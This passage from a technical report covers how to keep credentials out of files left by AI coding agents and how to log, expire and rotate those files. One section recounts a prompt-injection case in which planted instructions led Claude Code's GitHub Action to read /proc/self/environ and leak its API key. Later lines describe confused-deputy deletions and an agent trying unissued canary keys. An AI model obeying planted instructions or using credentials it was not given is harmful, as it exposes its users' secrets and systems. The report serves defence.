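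Suppose a developer starts from `all` and excludes `AWS_*` and `*PASSWORD*`:

| Variable | Contents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `OPENAI_API_KEY` | A key | Removed in step 2 |
| `TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM` | A harmless setting for a text library | Removed in step 2 |
| `STAGING_PASSWORD` | A password | Removed in step 3 |
| `AWS_REGION` | The name of a region | Removed in step 3 |
| `DATABASE_URL` | An address with a password inside | Kept |
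| `STAGING_LOGIN` | A password | Kept |

The filter checks only variable names. A pattern such as `*_URL` would catch `DATABASE_URL`, but it would also remove variables that hold ordinary web addresses a program needs. Vaughan therefore recommends excluding `DATABASE_URL` and `REDIS_URL` by name, which works only for names that someone thought to list.

A list of permitted variables is safer. Bernstein, a program that launches other coding agents, passes on a basic set plus the keys that each agent needs for its own model, and drops the rest. `DATABASE_URL` then reaches the agent only if somebody adds it. But somebody has to find out which variables each tool needs, since a missing one can cause a confusing failure. Vaughan describes tools that gave an unexplained login error because Codex had removed `SENTRY_API_TOKEN`. A developer who doesn't know the cause might paste the token into a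 file, which would be worse.

According to OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*, Codex starts from `all` with the built-in filter on by default. The filter was off by default in an earlier edition, from when GPT-5.2-Codex was the default model. Setting `ignore_default_excludes = false` explicitly is best because it keeps the filter on in any version.

Secrets can still get past a well-configured filter. By default, Codex lets the agent request a login shell, which runs the developer's startup files and may export the filtered keys again. Setting `allow_login_shell` to false prevents this. Codex's shell snapshot may also let secrets past the filter, and `shell_snapshot = false` in the features list turns it off.

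The filter also has no effect on files. *Codex CLI Secrets Defence* (Vaughan, 2026) points out that Codex can open `.env` as ordinary text and pass the contents to the model. Codex has separate rules for file access, and an example in OpenAI's *Permissions* denies access to `**/*.env`. That pattern covers `.env` in any folder but not `.env.local` or `.env.bak`.

Vaughan suggests checking the filter by asking Codex to run `env | sort`, which lists the variables a command receives. On a working laptop, this would copy every secret the filter missed into the transcript, so the disposable test machine with its canary secrets is a better place to run it.

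### The file-reading tool that skipped the filter

Claude Code has an optional filter, `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB`. According to Anthropic, it strips Anthropic and cloud credentials, other variables that Claude Code recognizes as credentials, and credentials inside package registry addresses. It applies to shell commands, local MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run at set points in a session). The main Claude Code process keeps its credentials because it needs them to call the model.

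On Linux, a program can often read the environment variables of another program run by the same user through `/proc`, a folder where the kernel presents information about running programs as files. When the filter is on, Claude Code therefore also isolates shell commands so that they can't see other processes. This also stops commands such as `ps` and `kill` from working on programs outside that isolation.

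In June 2026, Microsoft researchers reported a route that these protections had missed in Claude Code's GitHub Action, which runs the agent on a build machine when somebody opens an issue or posts a comment. On a public project, strangers can do either, and their text can contain instructions aimed at the agent.

Shell commands ran in a sandbox with a cleaned environment, but the Read tool, which opens files, ran inside the main process. In a lab test, a planted instruction got the agent to read `/proc/self/environ`, which contains the environment of whichever process opens it. Because the main process opened it, the agent received the Anthropic API key. The key was returned as an ordinary tool result, so it also ended up in the transcript.

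Microsoft reported this to Anthropic on April 29. On May 5, Anthropic released version 2.1.128, in which the Read tool refuses to open some files under `/proc`. This blocks the route Microsoft found, but the process that runs the Read tool still holds the key, so the protection works only if the list of blocked files is complete.

A filter has to cover every tool that can reach a secret, including those that run inside the harness. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* warns that Claude Code's sandbox stops shell commands from reading credential files in `~/.aws`, but that only a separate permission rule stops the Read tool. A team can test for gaps by planting a canary and asking the agent to fetch it with each tool.

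Microsoft also recommends the Agents Rule of Two, under which an automated workflow should have at most two of three capabilities: processing untrusted text, accessing secrets, and being able to change things and communicate with the outside. The agent in the lab test had all three.

### System keychains and the fallback to files

A keychain keeps a tool's login out of plaintext files if the tool uses it. Codex stores its own login in a file by default, so users have to change `cli_auth_credentials_store` from `file` to `keyring`. OpenAI says the third option, `auto`, can fall back to a file. The same setting can therefore produce an encrypted entry on a laptop and a readable file on a server without a keychain.

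Cloudflare's *Store Wrangler's OAuth credentials in your OS keychain* describes an option, added in June 2026, that keeps Wrangler's login in a file but encrypts it and stores only the encryption key in the keychain. Anyone who finds the file in a backup or a container image can't read it without that key. Users have to opt in with `wrangler login --use-keyring`. Administrators can then run `wrangler whoami` to check where the login is stored.

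Encryption doesn't stop a program on the same machine from requesting the key from the keychain. On a Mac, Wrangler stores the key with the built-in `security` command. Unless Wrangler restricts access further, other programs the developer runs could probably retrieve the key without a prompt, as Silverfort found they could with Claude Code's login.

Grafana Labs' `gcx` tool handles a missing keychain more strictly than Codex's `auto` setting. Grafana Labs says `gcx` stops if the keychain is locked or unavailable, instead of writing a new login in plaintext. It uses a file only when somebody has deliberately turned keychain storage off. A misspelled value in the environment variable for this setting counts as "on", and a settings file from a downloaded repository can't turn keychain storage off unless the user chooses to trust it.

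`gcx` also checks that it can write to the keychain before a login or renewal, because some agents' sandboxes let programs read the keychain but not write to it. It does this by writing, reading and deleting a test value. Without this check, a tool could obtain new tokens, fail to save them, and be left with old ones that the issuer had already canceled.

Build servers are the main exception. In its guide, OpenAI tells keychain users to switch to file storage because the method it describes moves the login between machines as a file, `auth.json`. A script can't copy a keychain entry as easily, and a build server usually has nobody to unlock a keychain.

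OpenAI says that only one machine, or one series of jobs that never overlap, should use each copy of the resulting file, because renewing the login through one copy can make the others useless. Administrators can avoid two problems by setting separate rules for laptops and build servers. Requiring keychains everywhere would break this method, and permitting files everywhere would leave plaintext logins on laptops that don't need them.

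### Passing secrets through memory

Many copies of secrets come from the text of a command. The transcript records that text, and a saved approval may too. Other programs can often read a running program's arguments, so Grafana Labs warns against putting the keychain's password in the command that unlocks it.

A pipe avoids all of this. It is a small buffer in memory that carries one program's output directly to another program's input:

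```
get-secret staging | cloud login --password-stdin
```

Here `get-secret` stands for whatever command fetches a password from the company's secret store. The command's text contains no password, so the transcript and the saved approval don't either, but the login tool may still cache the token it receives in return. The agent also has to run the two halves together, because if it runs `get-secret staging` alone to check that it works, the password becomes a tool result and ends up in the transcript.

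A harness can also fetch its own credentials when it needs them. In one example in OpenAI's sample settings, Codex runs the command `fetch-codex-token` to get a token for a company's model proxy and refreshes it every five minutes. The settings file contains the name of the command instead of a key.

Some programs accept a secret only as a file. In Bash, `deploy --key-file <(get-secret staging)` gives the program a path that leads to a pipe, so nothing reaches the disk. This fails if the program reads the file twice or checks that it is an ordinary file. On Linux, the agent can then create a temporary file like this:

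```
(
  umask 077
  f=$(mktemp "$XDG_RUNTIME_DIR/key.XXXXXX") || exit 1
  trap 'rm -f "$f"' EXIT
  get-secret staging > "$f"
  deploy --key-file "$f"
)
```

- `umask 077` and `mktemp` keep other accounts out of the file from the start.
- On most Linux desktops, `XDG_RUNTIME_DIR` is a private folder that the system keeps in memory, so ordinary disk backups don't include it.
- `trap` deletes the file when the script ends, even if `deploy` fails.

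The agent should run all of this in one tool call, because a clean-up planned for a later call may never happen. A forced kill can still leave the file behind until the user logs out or the machine restarts. While the file exists, other programs under the same account can read it, and the operating system may move parts of memory to disk when memory runs short. Macs have no such in-memory folder by default, so the file has to go on the disk.

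The harness can also be set not to save its own records. According to Anthropic's documentation, setting `CLAUDE_CODE_SKIP_PROMPT_HISTORY` to 1 stops Claude Code from writing prompt history and transcripts. Codex has a `none` setting for its history. The user then can't resume the session, and an investigator loses what is usually the fullest record of it. Turning these records off is reasonable for short scripted jobs with a central log, but much less so for an agent that works on production systems.

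### Disposable sandboxes

A company can also let programs write freely and destroy the disk afterwards. It runs each task in a new container or virtual machine and deletes it at the end, along with its token caches, transcripts, snapshots and temporary files. This also removes files that nobody has listed in a register. Starting a virtual machine for every task is practical because Firecracker, software for running small virtual machines, can boot one in under 125 milliseconds, according to Anthropic.

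Anything that leaves the sandbox before then will survive:

- **Mounted folders:** These are folders on the host that the sandbox can use directly. If the project folder is one of them, saved approvals and scripts with passwords stay in it after the sandbox is gone. Mounting `~/.aws` so that the agent can log in gives it all the tokens there.
- **Uploads:** Build results, shared caches and logs stay on the build service after the machine is gone.
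- **Saved states:** Some platforms save a sandbox so that the user can return to it later, and the saved copy includes any token caches on its disk.
- **Renewed logins:** Under OpenAI's method for disposable build machines, the job deliberately copies `auth.json` to secure storage before the machine disappears.

Mounting the project read-only keeps the agent from adding files to it. Anthropic warns that the agent can still read any credentials there, and suggests copying in only the source files the task needs. Another option is an overlay, which stores the agent's changes in a separate layer so that someone can inspect them before applying or discarding them. A team could search that layer for secrets before applying the changes.

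An agent in a disposable sandbox still needs a source for its credentials. For its cloud sessions, Anthropic advises against putting API keys in environment variables, because everyone who uses the environment and any command Claude runs can read them.

When a customer sets environment variables for all commands, Cloudflare's sandbox software keeps them in memory outside the container, so they don't reach the container's disk or its backups. Cloudflare's *Environment variables* still advises against using them for long-lived keys, because a command that receives a key can write it to a file or send it elsewhere.

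### Workload identity

With workload identity, a program needs no stored key because the platform that runs it can say which program it is. For example, a build service knows which job it started and for which repository. The exchange works like this:

1. The platform gives the job a signed identity token, which names the repository and the job.
2. The job sends the token to the cloud provider.
3. The provider checks the signature against the platform's public key and compares the details with a rule that the company set up earlier, such as "jobs from this repository may read staging storage".
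4. The provider returns an access token that works for a short time.

When jobs use short-lived tokens and present a new identity token each time they need access, there is no permanent key to copy to disk. Tools may still cache the short-lived tokens or print them into a transcript, but most leftover copies are useless because the tokens expire quickly.

The main drawback is compatibility. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) notes that many services don't accept identity tokens, so a company has to build its own exchange for them. A secret store can partly solve this problem. According to *AI Identity* (2026), version 1.21 of HashiCorp's Vault accepts identity documents in the SPIFFE format, an open standard for identifying programs. The agent can then fetch a conventional API key without needing another secret to open the store. However, the agent still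 receives the key and can leave copies of it anywhere.

Workload identity suits cloud servers better than laptops, where usually no platform can confirm an individual agent's identity. *Agent Authenticator* (November 2026) proposes using hardware instead, as passkeys do for people. The agent's private key would stay in the hardware, so copying the agent's files would not copy the key. A person would sign a statement of what the agent may do. The proposal works alongside existing standards such as OAuth and MCP, but services would have to adopt it before it could replace the keys that agents use now.

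### Following one request through a credential broker

A credential broker adds the real secret to a request after the request has left the agent's sandbox. Cloudflare (2026) introduced one for its sandboxes in April, using small programs called outbound handlers. Suppose an agent needs to download code from a company's private server, `my-internal-vcs.dev`, which requires a token:

1. The agent's command sends an ordinary HTTPS request without a token.
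2. The sandbox's network redirects the request to a proxy on the same physical machine but outside the sandbox.
3. The proxy decrypts the request. It can do this because Cloudflare creates a certificate authority for each sandbox, which the programs inside trust, so they accept the proxy as the real server.
4. Cloudflare checks the address against the company's lists of denied and permitted hosts.
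5. The handler for `my-internal-vcs.dev` looks up the token for this particular sandbox and adds it to the request's headers.
6. The handler sends the request to the real server and passes the answer back to the agent.

The sandbox never contains the token, so no program inside can save it in a cache, a transcript or an approved command. Rotating the token is also simpler. According to Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic*, the company replaces it in one place and every later request uses the new one. Cloudflare can also record each request as it passes through, so security staff have a central log of what the agent did with its access.

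The token could still come back in the server's reply, because some test services repeat a request's headers. A handler should therefore add a token only to requests for the exact server that needs it.

Other companies put the broker in different places. Vercel adds the headers in its sandbox's firewall. *Caging the Agents*, a 2026 paper about AI agents in healthcare, describes a broker in a second container beside each agent. It reports that an earlier audit had found credentials in shell startup files, in `.env` files and in configuration files that every account could read. With the broker, the agent's container held no credentials that could spread this way.

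Some products use a broker for only part of the traffic. In NVIDIA's OpenShell, requests to the AI model go through a router that adds the real key outside the sandbox. But NVIDIA also describes placing credentials for other services, such as GitHub, in the sandbox's environment variables. An agent could still write those credentials to a file, so the claim that "the agent never sees the key" may hold for only some keys.

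### What a broker costs and can't cover

Cloudflare's handlers process only web traffic, on ports 80 and 443. Database connections normally use other ports, so the handlers don't protect the password in `DATABASE_URL`. This is a serious gap, since database passwords were the most common type of secret in Apiiro's study. SSH logins have the same problem. A company can block all other ports, but then the agent can't reach the database.

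*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a broker that also handles SSH. The broker performs the SSH action itself and gives the agent only the result. For web services, it offers narrowly defined actions instead of a general connection. The paper describes a working prototype and a plan for evaluating it against planted instructions and misuse of SSH.

HTTPS also makes brokers harder to set up. Cloudflare's sandboxes trust the proxy's certificate automatically, but in its ordinary containers the customer has to turn on HTTPS interception and install the certificate each time the container starts. Programs that keep their own list of trusted certificates need a separate setting. Some programs may never use a proxy that a company runs itself. Anthropic cites the `fetch` function in Node.js, which ignores the usual proxy settings by default.

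A custom tool can avoid the certificate problem. The agent asks an MCP server to download the code, and a service outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request. But someone has to build such a tool for each service, which may be why the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (March 2026) found that agent software still handles secrets without standardized practices.

A broker's most important limit is that it protects the key but not the access the key gives. If a planted instruction tells the agent to delete a repository, the agent can send that request without a token, and the broker will add one. *AI Identity* calls this the confused-deputy problem, in which the service correctly confirms that the agent has permission, but an attacker has chosen the target. The same can happen without an attacker if the agent mistakes production data for test data.

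A broker can reduce this danger by checking each request. One of Cloudflare's examples allows only GET requests, which normally read data without changing it. The broker in *Caging the Agents* limits the number, size and destination of requests. Such rules work best for simple tasks. If an agent's job includes deleting old test data, the broker has to permit deletions, and it can't easily distinguish correct deletions from mistaken ones.

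An attacker who takes over a sandbox can misuse the broker's connection only while it is open, whereas someone who copies an API key can use it from anywhere until somebody revokes it. But the broker holds all the keys in one place, so it needs better protection than any single laptop.

### Which files does each design remove?

For agents that run on servers, a disposable sandbox with a broker keeps the most secrets off disk, and the broker can get its own credentials through workload identity. On laptops, where developers want to use their own files and logins, a more realistic combination is keychains, a short list of permitted variables, and pipes for anything else. This leaves more files to manage than the sandbox does.

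| Design | Files it removes | Files that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Environment filter | Copies of the filtered variables that commands would have printed or saved | Login caches; `.env` files and copies of them; copies of variables the filter missed |
| System keychain | Plaintext login caches of tools that support it | Transcripts; saved approvals; keys pasted into MCP configuration |
| Pipes and memory | Saved approvals that contain passwords; most temporary secret files | Caches written by the program that receives the secret; transcripts of commands that print it |
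| Disposable sandbox | Everything on the sandbox's own disk | Files in mounted folders; uploads; saved states |
| Workload identity | Files with permanent keys for services that support it | Caches and transcripts with short-lived tokens |
| Credential broker | Caches, transcripts, approvals and configuration files with the keys it handles | Files with database passwords, SSH keys and other secrets it doesn't handle |

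## How should the remaining files be logged, expired and rotated?

Copying the missing files into the central log would close the gap in it, but would also expose any secrets in those files to more people. Investigators could read all of `~/.cloud/cache/4f1c.json`, including the refresh token, which only one developer's account could read before. The token would also be in a database that perhaps forty analysts can search, and in that database's backups for a year or more.

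OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, warns about secrets in protocol logs in the first entry of its top ten for MCP. The eighth entry, *MCP08:2025*, tells companies to log the parameters of every tool call. Those parameters include any passwords in commands, so it also tells companies to redact sensitive fields before storing them. A simpler solution for files is to log that each one exists and leave out its contents.

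### A record without the secret

At 9:14:32 in the earlier investigation, an agent ran `cloud login` and the program saved two tokens. A monitoring program on the laptop, built on one of the tracers described earlier, could have sent this invented record to the central log:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-10T09:14:32.618Z",
  "host": "laptop-14",
  "path": "~/.cloud/cache/4f1c.json",
  "size": 2148,
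  "mode": "0600",
  "process": {"name": "cloud", "id": 48213, "parents": [48209, 47980]},
  "session": "c3e1-77a0",
  "tool_call": "call-0187",
  "secrets": [
    {"field": "access_token", "tag": "k3:7be2f09c...", "expires": "2026-11-10T17:14:32Z"},
    {"field": "refresh_token", "tag": "k3:d04a5e11...", "expires": null}
  ]
}
```

The process numbers link the file to the agent. Process 48213, the login program, wrote the file. Its parent, 48209, is a shell, and the shell's parent, 47980, is Claude Code. This identifies the harness but not the tool call, because Claude Code may run several at once. If tracing is on, the monitor can read the identifier that Claude Code gives to shell programs and look up the matching tool call in the harness log. Otherwise it has to match on the time and the command's text, and may pick the wrong call when two overlap.

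Each `tag` is a fingerprint of a token. If someone finds a token in a public repository, security staff can compute its tag, search the log for it, and learn which laptop and session the token came from. They can also see every other registered file that held the token.

Some credentials also have a public identifier, such as an AWS access key ID. The record should include it, because the provider's log does too. In the investigation, the records would have shown which of the fourteen developers' laptops held a refresh token. A public identifier wouldn't have identified the intruder's minute-old token, because that token never existed on the laptop.

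The monitor has to find the secret before it can compute a tag. This is easy for files in the register, where the field to read is already known. In an unfamiliar file, the monitor depends on a scanner, which misses some secrets. A fingerprint of the whole file is a poor substitute for a tag because it changes whenever any character in the file changes.

### Why the fingerprint needs a key

A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, and there is no practical way to calculate the input from the output. But anyone who has the output can hash guesses at the input and look for a match.

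The password `plum-kettle-42` is two common words and a two-digit number. With a list of 10,000 words, there are 10,000 × 10,000 × 100 = 10 billion passwords of that form. A good graphics card can compute that many hashes with SHA-256, the usual hash function, in about a second. Anyone who could read a log of plain hashes could therefore recover the weak passwords. A random API key of 40 letters and digits is safe, with about 5 × 10⁷¹ possibilities, but a company can't assume all its secrets are that strong.

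Sample code in MCP Security Standard's *MCP-LOG-01 — Comprehensive Audit Logging*, from a small community project, has this weakness. It logs the first 16 hexadecimal digits of a SHA-256 hash of a tool call's arguments. Shortening the hash barely helps, because 16 digits still allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values, and the chance that any of 10 billion wrong guesses matches by accident is less than one in a billion. An attacker would also have to guess the other arguments, which isn't hard for a routine command. And because the code hashes all the arguments together, the same password in two different commands gives two unrelated hashes, so the hashes can't be used to trace copies of the password.

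The solution is a keyed hash:

tag = HMAC(k, secret)

HMAC is a standard method for mixing a secret key, k, into a hash. Equal secrets still produce equal tags, but a reader of the log who doesn't have k can't test any guesses. The `k3` in the record shows which key the monitor used. When the company changes the key, it has to keep the old one for as long as it keeps the old records, or nobody can search them. (OWASP recommends HMAC too, but for detecting changes to log files.)

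For most companies, it is probably good enough to keep the key k on each laptop, in a file that only the monitor's own account can read. All the laptops need the same key, so an intruder could take it from any one of them, but would also need to reach the central log to start guessing secrets. A central service could compute the tags instead and limit requests. At ten requests per second, 10 billion guesses would take about 32 years. But every secret would then pass through that service.

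### Redaction before writing or on export

Transcripts and harness events are mostly free text, so a password can be anywhere in them. A harness can mask secrets before it writes anything to disk, or keep the full text locally and mask only what it exports.

According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex redacts secrets from the memory files it generates from past sessions. Codex also masks prompts by default when it exports data, but the exported snippets of tool output could still contain a password.

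The same mistake has different consequences in the two places:

| Mistake | Redaction before writing | Redaction on export |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a secret | The secret is on the laptop, and in the central log if the harness exports that text | The secret is in both places |
| Masks harmless text | Nobody can recover the text | The original is on the laptop until the clean-up |

Masking secrets before writing them to disk can also cause the agent to make mistakes. If a developer resumes a session after the password has been masked as `***`, the agent may try to log in with the asterisks or write them into a configuration file.

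Both methods usually depend on text patterns. MCP Security Standard's *MCP-LOG-02 — Secret Redaction in Logs* gives an example with three: one for `api_key=` and close variants, one for `Authorization: Bearer`, and one for `password=`. Each masks everything up to the next space, except that the `api_key=` and `password=` patterns also stop at an `&`. Applying them by hand to invented log lines gives:

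| Text | Result |
|---|---|
| `dbtool --password=plum-kettle-42` | Masked |
| `API_KEY=abc123 deploy` | Missed, because the pattern is in lower case |
| `{"password": "plum-kettle-42"}` | Missed, because a colon follows the name |
| `Calling API with abc123` | Missed, because no pattern fits |
| `{"cmd":"dbtool --password=plum-kettle-42","exit":0}` | Masked, along with the exit code and the closing brace |

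The fourth line has the same wording as the message in the project's own sample code, so the sample would normally log the key it is supposed to hide. Masking the fifth line makes it impossible for a log collector to parse, and the collector may discard it.

Exact matching makes fewer mistakes. A harness that knows the value of `STAGING_PASSWORD`, because it passed the variable to a command, can mask that string wherever it appears. This would catch all the forms in the table, though not a base64 copy. It seems best to mask known values before writing, when a false match does the most harm, and to use patterns on export, when the original text is still available. Replacing a secret with its tag rather than asterisks would also let investigators trace it. Microsoft's *MCP01*, its guidance on the first OWASP entry, describes redaction as a safety net and not a primary control, which is about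 right given how much redaction misses.

### When should a file expire?

A file with a secret should last no longer than somebody needs it. For a token cache, that usually means until the end of the working session. Companies can automate the cleanup for Claude Code with a hook that, for example, runs `cloud logout` when a session ends. The hook should first check that no other session is using the same login. According to Anthropic, users can't remove hooks that their organization deploys through managed settings.

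A hook won't run if somebody kills the harness or the battery dies. The harness can clean up the next time it starts, as Claude Code does with the small files it uses to track running sessions. A scheduled job that deletes old files is more dependable, because it works even if the developer never opens the harness again. The job should also cover core dumps, which are copies of a program's memory that the operating system may save after a crash. Doppler, which sells secrets management, warns that a core dump from an MCP server can contain every credential the server loaded at startup.

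Backups can keep files past any of these limits. If Claude Code deletes a transcript after 30 days and the company keeps nightly backups for a year, a password in that transcript can last about 13 months. The company loses almost nothing by excluding token caches from backups, since developers can log in again. Excluding transcripts is riskier, because a disk failure would then destroy the only copy.

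The project's own `.gitignore` should list saved approvals and similar files, and somebody has to tell git to stop tracking any that are already in the repository. For npm packages, a list of files to include is safer than a list of files to exclude, because it also keeps out files nobody thought of.

### What the agents' own settings allow

The main coding agents differ most in whether they have an age limit at all:

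| Agent | Default | How to shorten it | How to delete one session or project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 30 days | `cleanupPeriodDays`, at least 1 | `claude purge` |
| Claude Desktop and Cowork | No limit | `desktopSessionCleanupPeriodDays` | `claude purge` |
| Codex | No age limit in the settings OpenAI lists | `persistence = "none"` or a size cap for the history file; `--ephemeral` for single scripted runs | `codex delete` |
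| Gemini CLI | 30 days | `maxAge` or `maxCount` | `gemini --delete-session` |
| OpenClaw | 10 gigabytes of sessions per agent | Optional age limit for archived sessions | Not stated |

If an administrator sets Claude Code's `cleanupPeriodDays` limit in managed settings instead of in a user's settings file, Anthropic says the limit also applies to Desktop and Cowork transcripts, and the clean-up still runs when the user's file has an error. Claude Code skips the clean-up in sessions that use the `--bare` option, so a build server that runs only such sessions will keep its transcripts indefinitely.

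Codex takes more work. OpenAI's *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of its sample settings, lists a size cap for the history file but no age limit. *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex stores full sessions as separate files in dated folders under `~/.codex/sessions` and compresses old ones instead of deleting them. Forking a session to try another approach from the same point copies the earlier conversation, including any password in it, into a new file. According to a report in Codex's issue tracker, cited in *Codex CLI Session Archiving* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex creates session files with mode 0644, so other accounts on a shared server may be able to read them.

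Users can confuse archiving with deleting. According to OpenAI's command reference, `codex archive` only hides a session from the list, while `codex delete` removes it permanently. In the ChatGPT app, users have to archive a Codex chat before they can delete it, so someone who stops after archiving still has the chat.

Deleting a local file also leaves the vendor's copy in place. OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app* says that OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it keeps them for legal or safety reasons or has already separated their content from the account for training. Anthropic keeps commercial customers' data for 30 days by default, and consumers' data for five years if they have agreed to its use for improving models. Enterprise customers can set their own retention periods for chats and projects, but Anthropic warns that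 these don't cover features that run Claude Code in the cloud.

### What early deletion costs

The intruder in the earlier investigation used the token three weeks after the login. Under Claude Code's default limit, investigators who noticed that same morning would have had nine days left to save the transcript, but a seven-day limit would have deleted it two weeks earlier.

The limit also deletes transcripts that users want to keep. dev.ua reports that several users complained on GitHub about missing transcripts, and that Anthropic defended the 30-day limit as a security measure because transcripts can contain credentials. The developer Willison (2025), who had 379 megabytes of transcripts and called the deletion "nasty", recommended setting the limit to 99,999 days, or about 274 years. A company that wants a short limit should therefore set it in managed settings, because some of its developers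 may already have raised it.

Records like the one for `4f1c.json` make this conflict much less severe. OWASP considers it a sign of weakness when logs are stored locally and deleted often, and cites the payment card industry's minimum of one year. A company can meet that minimum with records that contain tags, and still delete the transcripts after a month or less. It then loses the detail of why the agent acted, which only the transcripts contain.

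When an incident begins, somebody should copy the transcripts to a restricted folder before anyone opens Claude Code on the affected laptop. The clean-up runs at startup, so a developer who opens the program to look for an old session may delete that session.

### What to do when a secret turns up

If security staff find a working secret in one of these files, the first impulse is to delete the file. They should do that last:

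1. Cancel the secret at the issuer.
2. Check the issuer's log for any use that nobody can explain, going back to when the file first appeared.
3. Search for other copies.
4. Save what investigators need, then delete the copies.

Deleting a file before revoking its secret leaves the secret working in every copy that nobody has found. It also destroys evidence, such as when a program wrote the file and who could read it. Deleting a login cache first can also make the token harder to revoke, because many logout commands read the token from the cache and send it to the issuer for revocation. Without the file, the command has nothing to send, and a stolen copy of the refresh token keeps working.

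Canceling first means that the search in step 3 doesn't have to be perfect, because a missed copy holds only a dead password. (This assumes that the new one isn't `plum-kettle-43`.)

If a production service depends on the key, canceling it will cause an outage. To avoid that, staff can create a replacement, switch the service over and then cancel the old key, all within the hour. If there are signs that somebody is misusing the key, canceling it immediately usually does less harm than waiting, even with the outage. Canceling a long-lived AWS key may not be enough, because any role keys that somebody has already obtained with it keep working until they expire or an administrator revokes the role's sessions. An intruder may also have created new keys or accounts, which is a good reason to do step 2 before spending days looking for copies.

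The tags show which registered files held the secret. An exact text search covers the other files, but it has to decompress Codex's old sessions and include forks.

Staff should act on the file immediately only if it is in a public repository. In that case, they should make the repository private while somebody else cancels the key, but still assume that a stranger has copied it.

### Canary secrets as alarms

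A company can also keep canary secrets, like those on the test machine, permanently on real laptops. It creates a key that has no permissions, puts it in a likely place such as an old-looking credentials file, and sets an alarm for any attempt to use it, since nobody has a legitimate reason to. If each laptop has a different key, the alarm shows which laptop the key came from.

Planting a canary key in a file is one of the few ways to detect the file's theft when no log covers it, but the key raises an alert only if the thief tries it. The Nx attackers did their documented damage with GitHub tokens, so they might never have tried an AWS canary. A careful thief may also recognize keys from well-known canary services, so a key from the company's own cloud account is a better choice.

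Most false alarms come from the company's own tools. TruffleHog can check whether a key works by contacting the provider, which sets off the alarm if the key is a canary. With 200 laptops and a weekly scan, that would be 10,400 alarms a year, so the company has to exclude the canaries from the scan or ignore requests from the scanner's address. Ignoring the address is riskier, because an intruder on the scanner's machine could use the keys unnoticed.

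If each canary then goes off by accident once every 20 years, perhaps because a developer tries an old key, the company would get 10 false alarms a year. If it also had one real theft every two years, about one alarm in 21 would be real, which is a good rate for security alerts.

An agent may also find the canary and try it. This sets off a false alarm about theft, but the company learns that its agent uses keys nobody gave it. The agent will probably also have copied the canary into its transcript, in which case later alarms won't show which file a thief took.

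### What the rules require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. These records must help identify risks and monitor the system after its release. Other articles require the companies that supply or use such a system to keep any logs they control for at least six months, so Claude Code's transcripts, which are kept for 30 days, wouldn't be enough on their own.

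None of this applies yet. In July 2026, the EU amended the act and moved the date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, which include Article 12. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A coding agent on a developer's laptop is usually not a high-risk system. Even for systems that are, Article 12 doesn't mention files that tools write, and a login program saving a token is not obviously an event that bears on the system's risks.

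The main American guidance is the *Guide to Computer Security Log Management*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2006 and began revising with a draft in 2023. It covers how to generate, store, analyze and dispose of logs, and warns that logs can capture passwords by accident. It leaves organizations to decide which sources to log, so a company could follow it without logging file writes on laptops.

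OWASP's two lists are voluntary, and the one for MCP is still in beta. The MCP list's entry on logging includes seven fields, among them the session, the tool and a summary of the response, but none for files. Its entry on secrets is more relevant because it covers long-lived tokens and secrets in a model's memory. OWASP's separate *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, from December 2025, covers leftover credentials mainly under identity and privilege abuse, as a risk that an agent will reuse them.

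So a company could satisfy all four documents and still have no record of `~/.cloud/cache/4f1c.json`. General duties to protect credentials may well apply to the file, but none of the four specifically requires anyone to list, log or delete it.
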